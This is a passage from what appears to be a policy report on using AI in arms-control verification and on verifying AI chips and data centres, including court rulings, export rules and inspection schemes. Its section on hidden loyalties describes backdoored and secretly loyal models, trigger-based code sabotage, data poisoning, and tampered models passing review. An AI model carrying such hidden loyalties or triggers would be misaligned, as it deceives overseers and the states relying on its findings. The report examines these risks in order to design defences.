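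The judges thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates to it. They did not require proof that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use. The government had abandoned that claim about the version of Claude it used, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the question was what Anthropic does, not why, the Associated Press reported in *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

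By this standard every AI supplier is a risk to every customer, since every supplier trains its model. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented for a related reason, objecting that Congress wrote the law against threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not against an American company that openly builds in safety restrictions (MeriTalk, *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). In August a federal court in California had struck down a parallel designation, under a different law, as unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November.

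The ruling is weak evidence that developers manipulate their models, because the court found no sabotage and the restrictions were not secret. It does show how a government with great leverage over its suppliers views the problem. The Pentagon could write the contract, test the model, exclude the developer and win in court. Kestria would have none of these options with the developer of a model that examines its quarries, and it has more reason to worry because that developer is foreign.

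### Hidden loyalties

When a model openly refuses a task, the user at least knows that something is wrong. But a maker could also train a model to favour somebody secretly. *AI Integrity*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, describes several ways to do this. A systematically biased model favours the same side throughout, which ordinary tests can usually catch. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until it meets a trigger. For example, it might overlook any building with a certain pattern painted on the roof. A model with a secret loyalty needs no trigger, and could rank evidence against its patron's allies slightly lower whenever such evidence came up.

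The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* describes two experiments that show why researchers take this seriously. In 2024, researchers trained models to write normal code when told the year was 2023 and insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Simple attempts to remove the trigger failed. In another experiment, researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked teams of auditors to find it. Only teams with the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the team that could only question the model failed. An inspectorate that rents a closed model would also only be able to question it.

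Both results come from experiments, and the commentary names no developer that has planted a loyalty in a model on sale. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* calls the threat neglected but tractable. Less sinister changes already cause problems. In *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini complain that closed models sometimes quietly stop working for security tasks, and they cannot tell why. They sell security software and so have an interest in the matter, but an inspectorate would also struggle to tell a hidden safeguard from a bad or biased model.

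The Foundation for American Innovation is mostly concerned with who checks the models. The American bodies that test frontier models belong to the executive branch. They have strong reason to look for models loyal to a company or a foreign power, but much less reason to look for models loyal to the executive. Their access to examine a model also gives them a chance to shape it. The Foundation proposes an evaluator that answers to Congress, perhaps inside its audit office, GAO. That might reassure American voters but would do little for Kestria, which would still be relying on one branch of a foreign government to check another.

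### What a 99 percent accurate model does to an innocent state

Suppose a treaty covers 10,000 sites, ten of which are breaking the rules, and an AI model checks them all. It catches 99 percent of violators and wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent sites.

On average, the model flags 9.9 of the ten violators and 1 percent of the 9,990 innocent sites, or 99.9. Of the roughly 110 flagged sites, only 9 percent are violators (9.9 ÷ 109.8). The model's accuracy has not changed, but innocent sites are so much more common that a 1 percent error rate among them produces about ten times as many flags as the violators do.

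If Kestria has 100 of the sites, all of them innocent, and the errors fall at random, it has a 63 percent chance of at least one false flag. When the model flags the Kestrian quarry, the probability that the quarry is a launch site is 9 percent before anyone looks further. But members of the treaty's council may hear that a 99 percent accurate system has found a launch site and conclude that Kestria is almost certainly guilty.

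Kestria could make that point with simple arithmetic if the secretariat published the number of sites, the number of flags and the error rates. But 9 percent is still far above the one in a thousand for an average site, so the council would be right to ask questions. To clear itself, Kestria has to show that the long vehicles in the photograph carry stone. It needs the photograph, someone who can interpret it, and ideally a chance to rerun the model on other pictures of the quarry. Without access to analysis, it can only deny the charge, which a guilty state would also do.

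With the same numbers, a bias would be hard to detect. If somebody tripled the model's false-alarm rate for Kestria, the country would expect three false flags instead of one. An unbiased model would produce three or more about 8 percent of the time, so Kestria could not prove much from a single round. Shielding an ally would be even easier, because the developer would only have to suppress one or two flags among 10,000 sites, and nobody investigates a site that the model has passed.

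### What open weights would fix

An open-weight model protects best against withholding by a supplier. The inspectorate can run it on its own computers, so no supplier can switch it off or see the data. This arrangement would also have avoided much of the dispute over Palantir. Everyone can use the same version for years. Kestria could download the model, give it the photograph of the quarry, and check whether its answer matched the secretariat's. That would improve Kestria's access to tools and analysis, and also its recourse if the council had to hear the result.

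A model's weights reveal little about how it came to behave as it does. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla counted 16 notable open releases, none of which gave the full recipe for its training data. An American inspector might suspect a Chinese model of a secret loyalty. Publishing the weights would help auditors look for one, but they might still miss it. Makers can also become less open. @IT notes that Meta moved from open models to a closed one, and that Alibaba restricts commercial use of its largest open-weight model.

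Openness also helps states cheat. A state that has the inspectors' exact model can photograph its own camouflaged launchers and adjust the netting until the model no longer detects them. The inspectorate could reduce this risk by privately retraining its copy on secret examples, but Kestria would then have to reproduce the results at the secretariat, under supervision, instead of at home.

### What several models would fix

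An inspectorate could also run models from different makers and compare their answers. Carvao, in *When federal agencies pick AI vendors they are buying different policy*, warns that an agency that changes its AI supplier may change what the system "notices, downplays, or misses". That is a risk for a government office, but an inspectorate can use disagreements between models to decide where its staff should look.

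The rule for combining the models' answers matters a great deal. The table uses the same 10,000 sites, gives each model the same error rates, and assumes that their mistakes are independent.

| Rule for flagging a site | Violators flagged | Innocent sites flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 9.9 | 100 | 9% |
| Either of two models | 10.0 | 199 | 5% |
| Both of two models | 9.8 | 1 | 91% |
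| At least two of three models | 10.0 | 3 | 77% |

If an inspectorate uses two models and both must agree to flag something, false alarms almost disappear, but either maker can protect an ally because its model can block any flag. If one model's flag is enough, either maker can harass an enemy. If two of three models from different makers must agree, no maker can protect an ally or harass an enemy alone. An inspectorate with an American, a Chinese and a third model might therefore be acceptable to governments that would each reject one of them.

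The assumption of independence is doubtful, though. Developers train on much of the same public text and many of the same pictures. @IT reports that in July the White House accused Chinese companies of improper distillation (training a model on another model's answers). If the accusation is true, a Chinese model may have inherited some mistakes from American models. Suppose all three models mistake the same 50 quarries for launch sites, in addition to making their independent errors. The two-of-three rule then flags about 63 sites, and only about one in six is a violator. The evidence against Kestria's quarry would also look stronger, since three models would agree about it.

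### What joint inspection and human review would fix

Under the Open Skies Treaty, all parties may examine a camera before anyone flies it. The parties to a missile treaty could examine the monitoring software in the same way. Their experts could read the code that loads the photographs, sets the threshold for a flag and records who opened each file. They could also compute a digital fingerprint of the model's weights and use it to check before each use that nobody had changed them. This would stop secret updates, which the appeals court took seriously as a possibility.

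It would not show that the original model was sound. Inspectors can read ordinary code to see what a program will do, but a model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read that way. The auditing experiment suggests that inspectors would need the training data as well as the weights, and makers of closed models are unlikely to give either to foreign experts.

For narrow tasks, the members could avoid this problem by training a small model themselves on labelled photographs that all of them had examined. It would be less capable than a frontier model in general, but it would only have to tell quarries from launch sites, and Kestria could insist on including plenty of its own quarries. Most of the photographs would still have to come from the members with satellites, and examples of real violations would be scarce. A determined member might also slip in poisoned examples,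 and the Foundation for American Innovation notes that a surprisingly small number can plant a trigger.

Human review is the most useful remedy for false alarms. If an analyst needs two days for each flagged site, 110 sites take 220 days, or roughly one person's working year. An inspectorate can manage that workload, and the review would clear most of the hundred innocent sites before the council heard about them. But an analyst who sees the model's confidence score first may just accept the model's judgment, so a better procedure would show the photograph first and mix in some sites that the model had not flagged.

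Review is much less effective at catching violations the model misses. Suppose a tampered model passed all ten violators. If analysts checked a random 100 of the sites it had passed, they would have only about a 10 percent chance of including one of the ten. Random checks work well only when errors are common. The inspectorate would do better to plant realistic test cases among the photographs and count how many the model flagged, although a model with a backdoor could still pass if the inspectorate didn't know the trigger.

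### Who pays for the computing

Even when a model's weights are free, running it takes expensive hardware. Tom's Hardware reports that Kimi K3, an earlier version of the leading open-weight model, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and that Mozilla recommends running it on 64 or more AI chips. Mozilla describes the model as open but says most of those who have it cannot run it. At tens of thousands of dollars a chip, the hardware alone would cost several million dollars. Smaller models are much cheaper to run but weaker. On the index that Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below.

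An inspectorate the size of the test ban organisation, whose 2025 budget was $139 million, could afford several million dollars, but Kestria's defence ministry, which has two analysts, probably could not. If each party had to buy its own machines, equal access to the weights would make little practical difference. Renting would spread the cost, but three American companies control most of the cloud market, so the treaty would again depend on a few suppliers. Donated computing would give the donors influence, as voluntary contributions already do at the IAEA.

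The fairest arrangement would probably be a shared computing centre that members pay for according to the UN's scale of contributions, with a guaranteed allowance of computing time for each. Checking all 10,000 sites again would cost as much as the original run, but a state contesting a finding would only have to rerun the model on one or two sites, which costs very little. So even a small allowance would give Kestria most of what it needs to defend itself. The members would still have to agree on which country hosts the computers and how the others could trust them, a problem that also arises when states try to verify one another's AI data centres.

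## Checking AI chips and data centres: supplier control and joint verification

Treaty members who share a computing centre have to trust the machines in it. States that agreed to limit AI itself would have the same problem on a larger scale. If they banned the release of any large model that had failed a safety test, for example, each would want to know what was running in the others' data centres. The country that exports the AI chips could build the verification tools and judge the results, as the United States has begun to do to keep its chips out of China. Alternatively, both sides could inspect the tools and share the results, much as the parties to the Open Skies Treaty do with cameras. The exporter's tools already cover more than 100,000 chips, but they show only where a chip is. Joint tools could show what the chips are doing, though much of the equipment did not yet exist in mid-2025.

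### How a chip can show where it is

Suppose an American company sells AI chips to a data centre in Kestria, and the US government wants to know whether they stay there. Each chip holds a secret key. A trusted server in Kestria's capital sends a chip a random number, the chip signs the number with its key and returns it, and the server times the exchange. The signature identifies the chip, and the response time sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server, because no signal travels faster than light.

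In optical fibre, light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the answer comes back after 4 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 800 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 400 kilometres of the server. Radio signals are about 50% faster, so a careful inspector would allow 600 kilometres. A smuggler can delay the answer, which makes the chip look farther away, but can't make it arrive sooner. Leaving a computer in Kestria to pass messages to a chip in China doesn't help, because the signal still has to go to China and back. To fake a nearby location, the smuggler would have to copy the key out of the chip.

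*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford University report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, says that any piece of hardware could carry such a check, which needs only limited internet access. It also warns that AI chips often break down, so a chip that stops responding has not necessarily left the country. The method is also imprecise, because a busy network slows the replies and a circle of 400 kilometres around a small country's capital includes several of its neighbours.

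These checks moved from demonstrations to commercial use in 2026. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a Heritage Foundation commentary that favours compulsory checks, reports that the timing method was demonstrated on Nvidia's H100 chips. In May Nvidia described its Fleet Intelligence service as generally available. Nvidia says a small program on each server sends readings to its cloud service, which also uses cryptography to check the chips' integrity. *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the service uses these readings and signal delays to judge whether chips are where they should be.

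But a chip can stay in its approved location and still serve a customer who shouldn't have access to it. In the Hindustan Times interview *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation cites a White House statement that the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on servers in Thailand. Those servers could have passed every location check while Moonshot was using them.

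### The Chip Security Act

Republican Bill Huizenga and Democrat Bill Foster introduced the Chip Security Act in the US House of Representatives in May 2025 to stop chip smuggling. Its requirements have varied since. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a mild version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, shortly after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro with smuggling Nvidia chips to China. That version did not force companies to install location tracking or remote shutdown, and it let the Commerce Secretary waive some of the rules.

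A June amendment posted by the House Rules Committee (2026) would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on every covered chip that is exported. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify reliably whether someone had illegally diverted the chip. By November the Senate had included the Act in its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

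Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that on 3 December 2026 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to include the Act in the final defence bill. The Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. It is not yet law, but it probably will be soon, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

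An industry group that includes Nvidia had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. But on 30 November, before the vote, Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" (firms that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, adds that Nvidia will keep inspecting customers' sites in person.

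### China's suspicion of a back door

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with American export limits. The US government had allowed Nvidia to resume sales to China about two weeks earlier. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reports that the regulator cited unnamed American AI experts as saying Nvidia had mature technology to locate its chips and disable them remotely. The regulator also mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking. *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (China Daily, 2025) adds that the regulator asked the company for proof as well as explanations.

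Nvidia denied the allegations and argued in a blog post that August, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, that a hidden control in a chip would be "a gift to hackers". It gave the example of the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found serious flaws. Nvidia accepted features such as those for finding a lost phone, because they are optional software that the user controls.

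The regulator had conflated location checks with remote shutdown. A location check reveals where a chip is, but nobody can use the result to switch the chip off. A licensing system does allow remote shutdown, because the chip works at full capacity only while it holds a valid licence. Harack and colleagues note that Intel already sells some processors with a licensing scheme. The regulator's statement, as Tang reports it, relied on what experts had said about Nvidia's abilities and gave no evidence that the H20 contained a kill switch.

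Still, Nvidia had no easy way to prove its denial. Harack and colleagues explain that the only ways to check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip destroy it. If Chinese engineers took one H20 apart and found nothing, they would still have to trust that the others were the same. Buyers therefore rely on the exporter's word about what is inside their chips, much as an exporter without location checks relies on the buyer's word about where the chips are.

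In December 2025 Nvidia presented its tracking software as optional for customers and said it would read data from the chips but could not change how they worked. The company also planned to publish the source code of the program that runs on customers' servers. These protections make the software much easier to inspect than a chip, but under the new requirement foreign neoclouds can no longer decline it. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia will use the software to verify chips during US government inspections and has disclosed no enforcement procedures or penalties. If the software wrongly placed a Kestrian firm's chips abroad, the firm would not know what penalty it faced or how to appeal.

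*The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, a commentary in the Indian trade publication DQIndia, predicts that compulsory tracking will make American technology look like an arm of the US government and raise doubts about its privacy. China's reaction to the proposal alone suggests that this is right, at least for America's rivals, but countries that badly want the chips have reacted differently.

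### What importing states have said

*US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes a rule the US Commerce Department announced on 16 November 2026, which covers who may use American chips as well as where they may go. Suppliers need an American licence for any data centre worldwide that provides more computing power than roughly 760 H100 chips to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Exporters also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the department considers unusually likely to let chips slip through to China. A country that tolerates evasion could face import restrictions.

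*Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) quotes the Singapore government's response that it does not condone companies that use their link with Singapore to break other countries' laws. The next day the prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls but could help the United States carry out checks there. Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* reports that Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's chip revenue but that only 1 percent of the chips were in use there, because most went straight to other countries. Wong added that the government knows exactly how data centres in Singapore use their chips. This gives it some protection, since it could answer an American accusation with its own records.

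Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators to comply. Richard Rudometkin, whose American company sells servers from a Malaysian base, told Martin that the rule risked "vilifying an entire region" and that honest customers now had to go through extra checks. But he said he would gladly adopt Nvidia's tracking software if it helped customers get their chips approved.

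The best argument for location checks, which Rudometkin's answer points to, is that they can replace refusals to sell. Exporters could check on a chip sold to Kestria, which makes the sale safer, whereas they could not check on rocket engines sold to India. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research institute RAND, that if exporters could verify what a buyer did with its chips, they could sell to countries that now face sweeping bans.

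Under the November rule, a good record with location checks does not entitle anyone to a licence. The rule also treats countries differently depending on their relations with Washington. In July, the Commerce Department let the government of the United Arab Emirates and approved companies there receive AI chips without a licence, according to *News and Updates* (2026) from BIS, the department's export control bureau. The department cited the country's military partnership with the United States and its commitment to invest in American AI infrastructure.

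The charge of digital colonialism best fits the rule's exemption for companies with headquarters in the United States, which need only file monthly reports. A Malaysian telephone company needs a licence to buy chips that an American cloud company can install nearby without one and rent to it. An adviser to AI companies quoted in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions* expects the rule to hurt research institutes and national AI projects that want to own their chips, and to affect firms that rent from American clouds much less. Kwet describes this kind of dependence. The US government can correctly reply that American companies are easier for it to police, but that doesn't help the Malaysian company.

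Singapore's and Malaysia's cooperation is weak evidence that they accept the arrangement freely, since both have a great deal to lose. The United States has never promised them chips. The claim to control computing in another country is new. Fedasiuk told the Hindustan Times that the Commerce Department had considered such a power in the mid-2000s, and that its lawyers had concluded the department did not have it.

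### The Oxford scheme, step by step

Harack and colleagues' scheme starts from a different position, because neither side has to accept the other's tools. They call the inspected state the Prover and the inspecting state the Verifier. Suppose Kestria and its larger neighbour have banned the release of any model that gives useful help with biological weapons, and Kestria wants to check a model that the neighbour has just trained. The scheme would work roughly like this:

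1. Experts from both countries inspect the checking equipment until both accept it as sound, which makes it mutually verified hardware. They inspect the rest of the neighbour's data centre too, and monitor it afterwards so that nobody can secretly rewire it.
2. The neighbour's AI chips sit behind a guarded boundary. All data going in or out has to pass through network devices that both sides have inspected.
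3. Those devices produce a cryptographic commitment for everything that passes. Kestria gets the commitments but not the data.
4. The neighbour sends the data in encrypted form to a neutral data centre, which the two countries have built and guard together. Computers there compare the data with the commitments and run Kestria's tests.
5. Both countries get the results, but neither sees the other's secret data or tests.

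A cryptographic commitment is a short string of characters computed from a file. The same file always gives the same string, and changing even a comma gives a different one. In practice, nobody can work back from the string to the file, or find another file that gives the same string. The neighbour can therefore hand over the string in January and the file in June, and a computer can quickly check whether the string was computed from that file.

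Kestria could guess the contents of a short file. If the file contained only "yes" or "no", Kestria could compute the string for each and see which one matched. To prevent this, the device mixes a long random number *r* into the file *m* before computing the string *c* = H(*r*, *m*), where H is a public formula. The neighbour reveals *r* and *m* together, and anyone who has both can repeat the calculation.

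A commitment proves that a file has not changed, but not that it was accurate. If the neighbour's officials wrote the logs, they could commit to false ones, so the scheme relies on inspected devices that handle the real traffic. These devices can be much simpler than AI chips, so the two countries could make them together in an older type of factory. Harack and colleagues estimate that such devices might take as little as several months of focused work, but they acknowledge many unanswered questions about the cost and difficulty of installing them on a large scale.

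They also describe a version that uses "confidential computing", a feature of some leading AI chips that runs a program in a protected area and produces the commitments itself. States could start sooner with chips that already have it. But they would have to trust the chipmaker again, and Nvidia did not intend the feature on its H100 generation to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. Harack and colleagues suggest running both versions side by side, so that a flaw in one would not defeat the whole check.

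Baker and colleagues were more cautious that same month, expecting states to be able to get around both kinds of technical check until researchers made substantial progress. One unsolved problem was how to prove from the traffic between chips that the chips had done only the work their owner declared. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could start much sooner, though nobody knows how well they would work against a government determined to hide something.

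Neither version would find a data centre that the neighbour had never declared. Harack and colleagues would use satellites, intelligence and signs of heavy electricity use to find such sites. Kestria has no satellites and few spies, so it would again rely on what larger countries chose to tell it.

### How many uses to check

A data centre may answer millions of requests a day. The neutral centre could not examine them all, so it would have to check a random sample from the log. If a share *p* of the logged requests break the rules, and checking a request that breaks them always reveals the violation, the chance that *n* checks find at least one violation is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

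If 0.1 percent of the neighbour's uses break the rules, a single random check has a 99.9 percent chance of finding no violation. The chance that 1,000 checks all find none is 0.999^1,000, or about 37 percent, so the chance of finding at least one is about 63 percent. Raising that to 99 percent takes about 4,600 checks.

| Share of uses that break the rules | Chance that 1,000 checks find one | Checks needed for a 99% chance |
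|---|---|---|
| 1% | Over 99.9% | 459 |
| 0.1% | 63% | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 10% | About 46,000 |

The same 4,600 checks would be enough for a log of ten million uses or ten billion, as long as the share of violations stayed the same, so sampling can monitor a very large data centre with relatively few checks. But it is very unlikely to catch a rare, serious breach. If the neighbour used its model once, among ten million uses, to design a weapon, 4,600 checks would have less than a one in 2,000 chance of finding it. An agreement would therefore need to have every large training run examined individually and rely on sampling only for everyday use.

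The draw also has to be random, and neither country would trust the other to make it. They can use commitments here too. Each country picks a secret number and commits to it, and then both reveal their numbers. A computer uses the sum to choose the entries. Neither country can control the result, because it can't change its number after seeing the other's. The neighbour must also have committed to the whole log before the draw, or it could alter the chosen entries.

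### Whether the scheme avoids concentrating power

Harack and colleagues argue that mutual verification, in which several competent parties inspect everything, might be enough to show that the checking tools can be trusted and that the parties are complying. That is an improvement on a tool that one company writes and one government uses. But Baker and colleagues warn that verification could "centralize information and power", and this could happen at several points in the Oxford scheme.

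A neutral data centre has to be in some country, and that country could cut off its electricity or seize its machines if the agreement collapsed. Encryption might keep the data safe, but verification would stop. Harack and colleagues treat the location as a political choice and note that it affects how states see the possibility of a party leaving the agreement. They also ask what kind of institution should oversee verification and whether it should be international at all. This matters because whoever hires the centre's guards and approves its software updates would have power over both sides.

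Encryption keys are another source of power. In one variant of the scheme, the inspected data centre locks each finished model with two keys, one from each side, and the owner cannot use the model until the inspecting side releases its key. This gives the owner a strong reason to cooperate, since it has already paid for the training, but it also lets the inspecting side delay the model's use by withholding its key. A great power with dozens of models could put up with a delay to one of them, but a delay would hurt Kestria far more, because it might have spent its whole AI budget on a single model.

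The tests raise the hardest version of the problem. Kestria has to keep some of its test questions secret, or the neighbour could train its model to pass them. But the neighbour can't be sure that secret tests are really about biological weapons. Each pass or fail can reveal one bit of hidden information, so 256 dishonest tests could reveal a 256-bit encryption key. Harack and colleagues propose that the parties develop ways to show that a secret test does what its author claims, though they accept that such methods may never be perfect. Releasing one overall result instead of hundreds would also help, although Kestria would learn less about what had gone wrong.

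### Better analysis reveals more secrets

An inspected state could raise the broader objection that any improvement in the analysis also improves spying. Its logs might contain military plans or a drug company's research, and a model that could recognise a disguised weapons project in them could probably recognise those too. Confidential computing protects the raw data, but verification requires releasing some conclusions drawn from it.

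Harack and colleagues give the example of checking for undeclared data centres by comparing the neighbour's account of its electricity grid with Kestria's own estimates. Kestria could arrange its estimates so that the results revealed where the neighbour's largest power users were, which would be useful in a war. The neighbour could in turn learn how much Kestria's intelligence service knew.

This problem gets worse over time, because a state has to decide what to disclose before it knows what later software could extract from it. Harack and colleagues wrote in 2025 that even detailed power readings from inside a data centre did not reliably show what kind of work the chips were doing. A government might therefore accept power meters as harmless. If analysts could later use a better model to identify military projects from the stored readings, the government would have revealed those projects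 too. Unlike the nuclear test ban's recordings, most of the data from data centres would be safer deleted after a fixed period, although this would sometimes destroy evidence of cheating.

Baker and colleagues would limit the damage by checking only projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, which would spare most universities and businesses. Harack and colleagues plan for a future in which developers can spread the training of a large model over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. Inspectors would then have to check small centres too, and would see far more people's secrets.

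### Which states could afford to take part

Even small countries would have enough staff to check everyday use. Suppose software tests the 4,600 sampled uses and wrongly flags 1 percent of the innocent ones. People would have to review about 46 false alarms and five or so real violations. At half an hour each, Kestria's two analysts could finish in two days. If they did not trust the software, perhaps because a rival's company made it, they could read all 4,600 themselves, but at ten minutes each that would take almost ten weeks.

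Checking a training run costs much more. One method that Baker and colleagues discuss is to repeat parts of the run on trusted computers and see whether the results match. If the neighbour trained its model on 10,000 chips for 100 days, repeating just 1 percent of the work would occupy 100 chips for 100 days. The chips alone would cost several million dollars, so Kestria would again have to share the cost with other states. The building housing the chips would also need guards whom both sides accepted.

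A party to the scheme needs engineers who can find a weakness that another government's best engineers have hidden in a network device, and such people would be harder to get than money. The United States and China have them. Britain, France, Japan and South Korea could probably put together a team, and Singapore could afford to hire one. Most countries could do neither, and the Oxford argument about watching the watchers depends on the parties being competent. If Kestria signed the inspection report without understanding the device, its signature would not make anyone more secure.

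Kestria could join a dozen similar countries in paying for one team that answered to all of them. It could also insist that two rival powers inspect each device, since an American team and a Chinese team are unlikely to overlook each other's tricks. Joint inspection would protect Kestria against a hidden weakness that favoured one of the powers, but not against a design that suited both.

### States that host the chips

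The Oxford scheme has two parties, a Prover and a Verifier, but many data centres involve more than two countries. Suppose a Chinese company rents American chips from a Malaysian firm in Johor, and the United States and China have agreed to check each other's training runs. Inspectors from both countries would want to enter a building in Malaysia, seal its machines and install devices on its network. If Malaysian banks and hospitals used the same building, their data would cross the same network boundary.

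The table shows Malaysia's position on the four levels of access under three arrangements. The last two columns depend on how states settle details that Harack and colleagues leave open.

| Level | Exporter's location checks | Joint scheme, Malaysia outside it | Joint scheme, Malaysia a full party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Poor: operators see their own chips, but the government gets nothing by right | Poor: results go to the two powers | Good: it gets the results |
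| Tools | Poor: Nvidia supplies them | Poor: others inspect devices on its soil | Good, if it has experts to inspect them |
| Analysis | Poor: Nvidia and US officials judge the readings | Poor | Fair: shared tests, but mostly written by larger states |
| Decision and recourse | Poor: no published way to appeal | Poor: it can only refuse to host | Fair: it can withhold consent or a key |

A joint scheme between two great powers could be almost as one-sided for a host country as the exporter's checks, and harder to resist. Malaysia can now play American and Chinese suppliers off against each other. It would lose that option if the United States and China agreed on a common set of verification devices and made them a condition of buying chips from either country.

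The technology does not require this. Harack and colleagues mention that more than two parties can supply encryption keys, so a host country could hold one for data about its own citizens. It could also send its own experts to inspections, receive any finding about a data centre on its territory before others acted on it, and have the two powers pay for the disruption. Each extra key would let another government block a check, so the two powers would probably resist sharing keys more than the other demands.

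Host countries have bargaining power because AI companies need their land and electricity. But a country that bargained alone and asked for too much might lose its next data centre to a neighbour. The countries named in the November rule would do better to agree on terms together before the United States and China reach an agreement.

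## Who would inspect under an international AI agreement

Countries that host AI chips can bargain better over inspections if they know whom the inspectors would work for. No government has signed an AI treaty that creates an inspectorate, but researchers have outlined several such treaties since 2025. One draft gives the main decisions to a council of fifteen countries, ten of them elected. Another version from the same institute gives those decisions to the United States and China. Although African, Latin American and Asian governments have said a great deal about access to AI, they have said very little about who should inspect it.

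### How past treaties chose their inspectors

Under a 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The chemical weapons ban instead relies on an inspectorate in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has about 100 inspectors of its own. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari compare these arrangements to work out what an AI treaty would need.

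Their essay came out of a two-day event in April 2026, where about 60 people analysed Uppsala University's database of arms control agreements. The database contains 99 mechanisms for verifying compliance, from agreements made between 1959 and 2015. The counts below are calculated from the percentages in *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, another team at the event.

| Who inspects | Two-party treaties | Treaties with more parties |
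|---|---|---|
| The parties themselves | 58 (95%) | 20 (53%) |
| An institution | 3 (5%) | 18 (47%) |

Andersson Sundén and colleagues count 33 treaties behind the 99 mechanisms, while Chennery and colleagues count 31. Neither team explains the difference. It does not affect the percentages, because both teams counted mechanisms and got the same results. A third team at the event also gives 31 treaties.

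Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that there is strong precedent for giving an AI treaty with many parties an inspectorate. There is a good practical case for one, because if each of 100 countries inspected all the others once a year, they would have to arrange 9,900 visits, more than three times the IAEA's roughly 3,000 verification activities. But the precedent is weaker than they suggest, since the parties still do the inspecting in just over half of the verification mechanisms in larger treaties. The figures also count each mechanism separately, so a few detailed treaties could dominate them.

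International institutions matter more when one state suspects another. According to Chennery and colleagues, these institutions conduct 9 of the 13 challenge inspections in the database, though their 21 percent share of all the mechanisms would predict only about three. Thirteen cases are too few to prove much, but an accused government probably finds it harder to dismiss an international inspector than one sent by a rival.

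One of the Uppsala findings looks wrong. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that all ten clauses against interfering with national technical means, and all seven against concealment, come from two-party treaties. Yet the nuclear test ban treaty forbids such interference, and the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which had over twenty parties, contains both kinds of clause. The database either omits these clauses or codes them differently, so its counts are only a rough guide.

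*Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on how thorough their verification was. Two American treaties with Moscow scored highest, at 59 and 57, and Open Skies scored 36. The paper found that agreements among many countries had weaker verification, even for equally dangerous weapons. It attributes the top scores to political symmetry, meaning that both sides wanted rigorous inspections and could demand them.

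That explanation does not fit the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which came fourth with 49 points even though Iran was the only party that had to open its nuclear sites. A treaty can evidently score well if it subjects one weaker party to very thorough inspection. The scores also depend on how the team weighted the criteria, and it gave the inspectors' independence less weight than the depth of their access.

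### Whether inspected states can answer back

A team at a 2026 hackathon used the same database as the Uppsala teams to code 128 agreements for access (the authority to see and inspect), burden (the weight of reporting and compliance) and recourse (the ability to challenge a finding). None of the Uppsala teams measured recourse. The hackathon team found that access and burden rose almost together, while recourse lagged behind both. The 128 agreements probably include many with no verification at all, which would explain why there are about four times as many as the Uppsala teams used.

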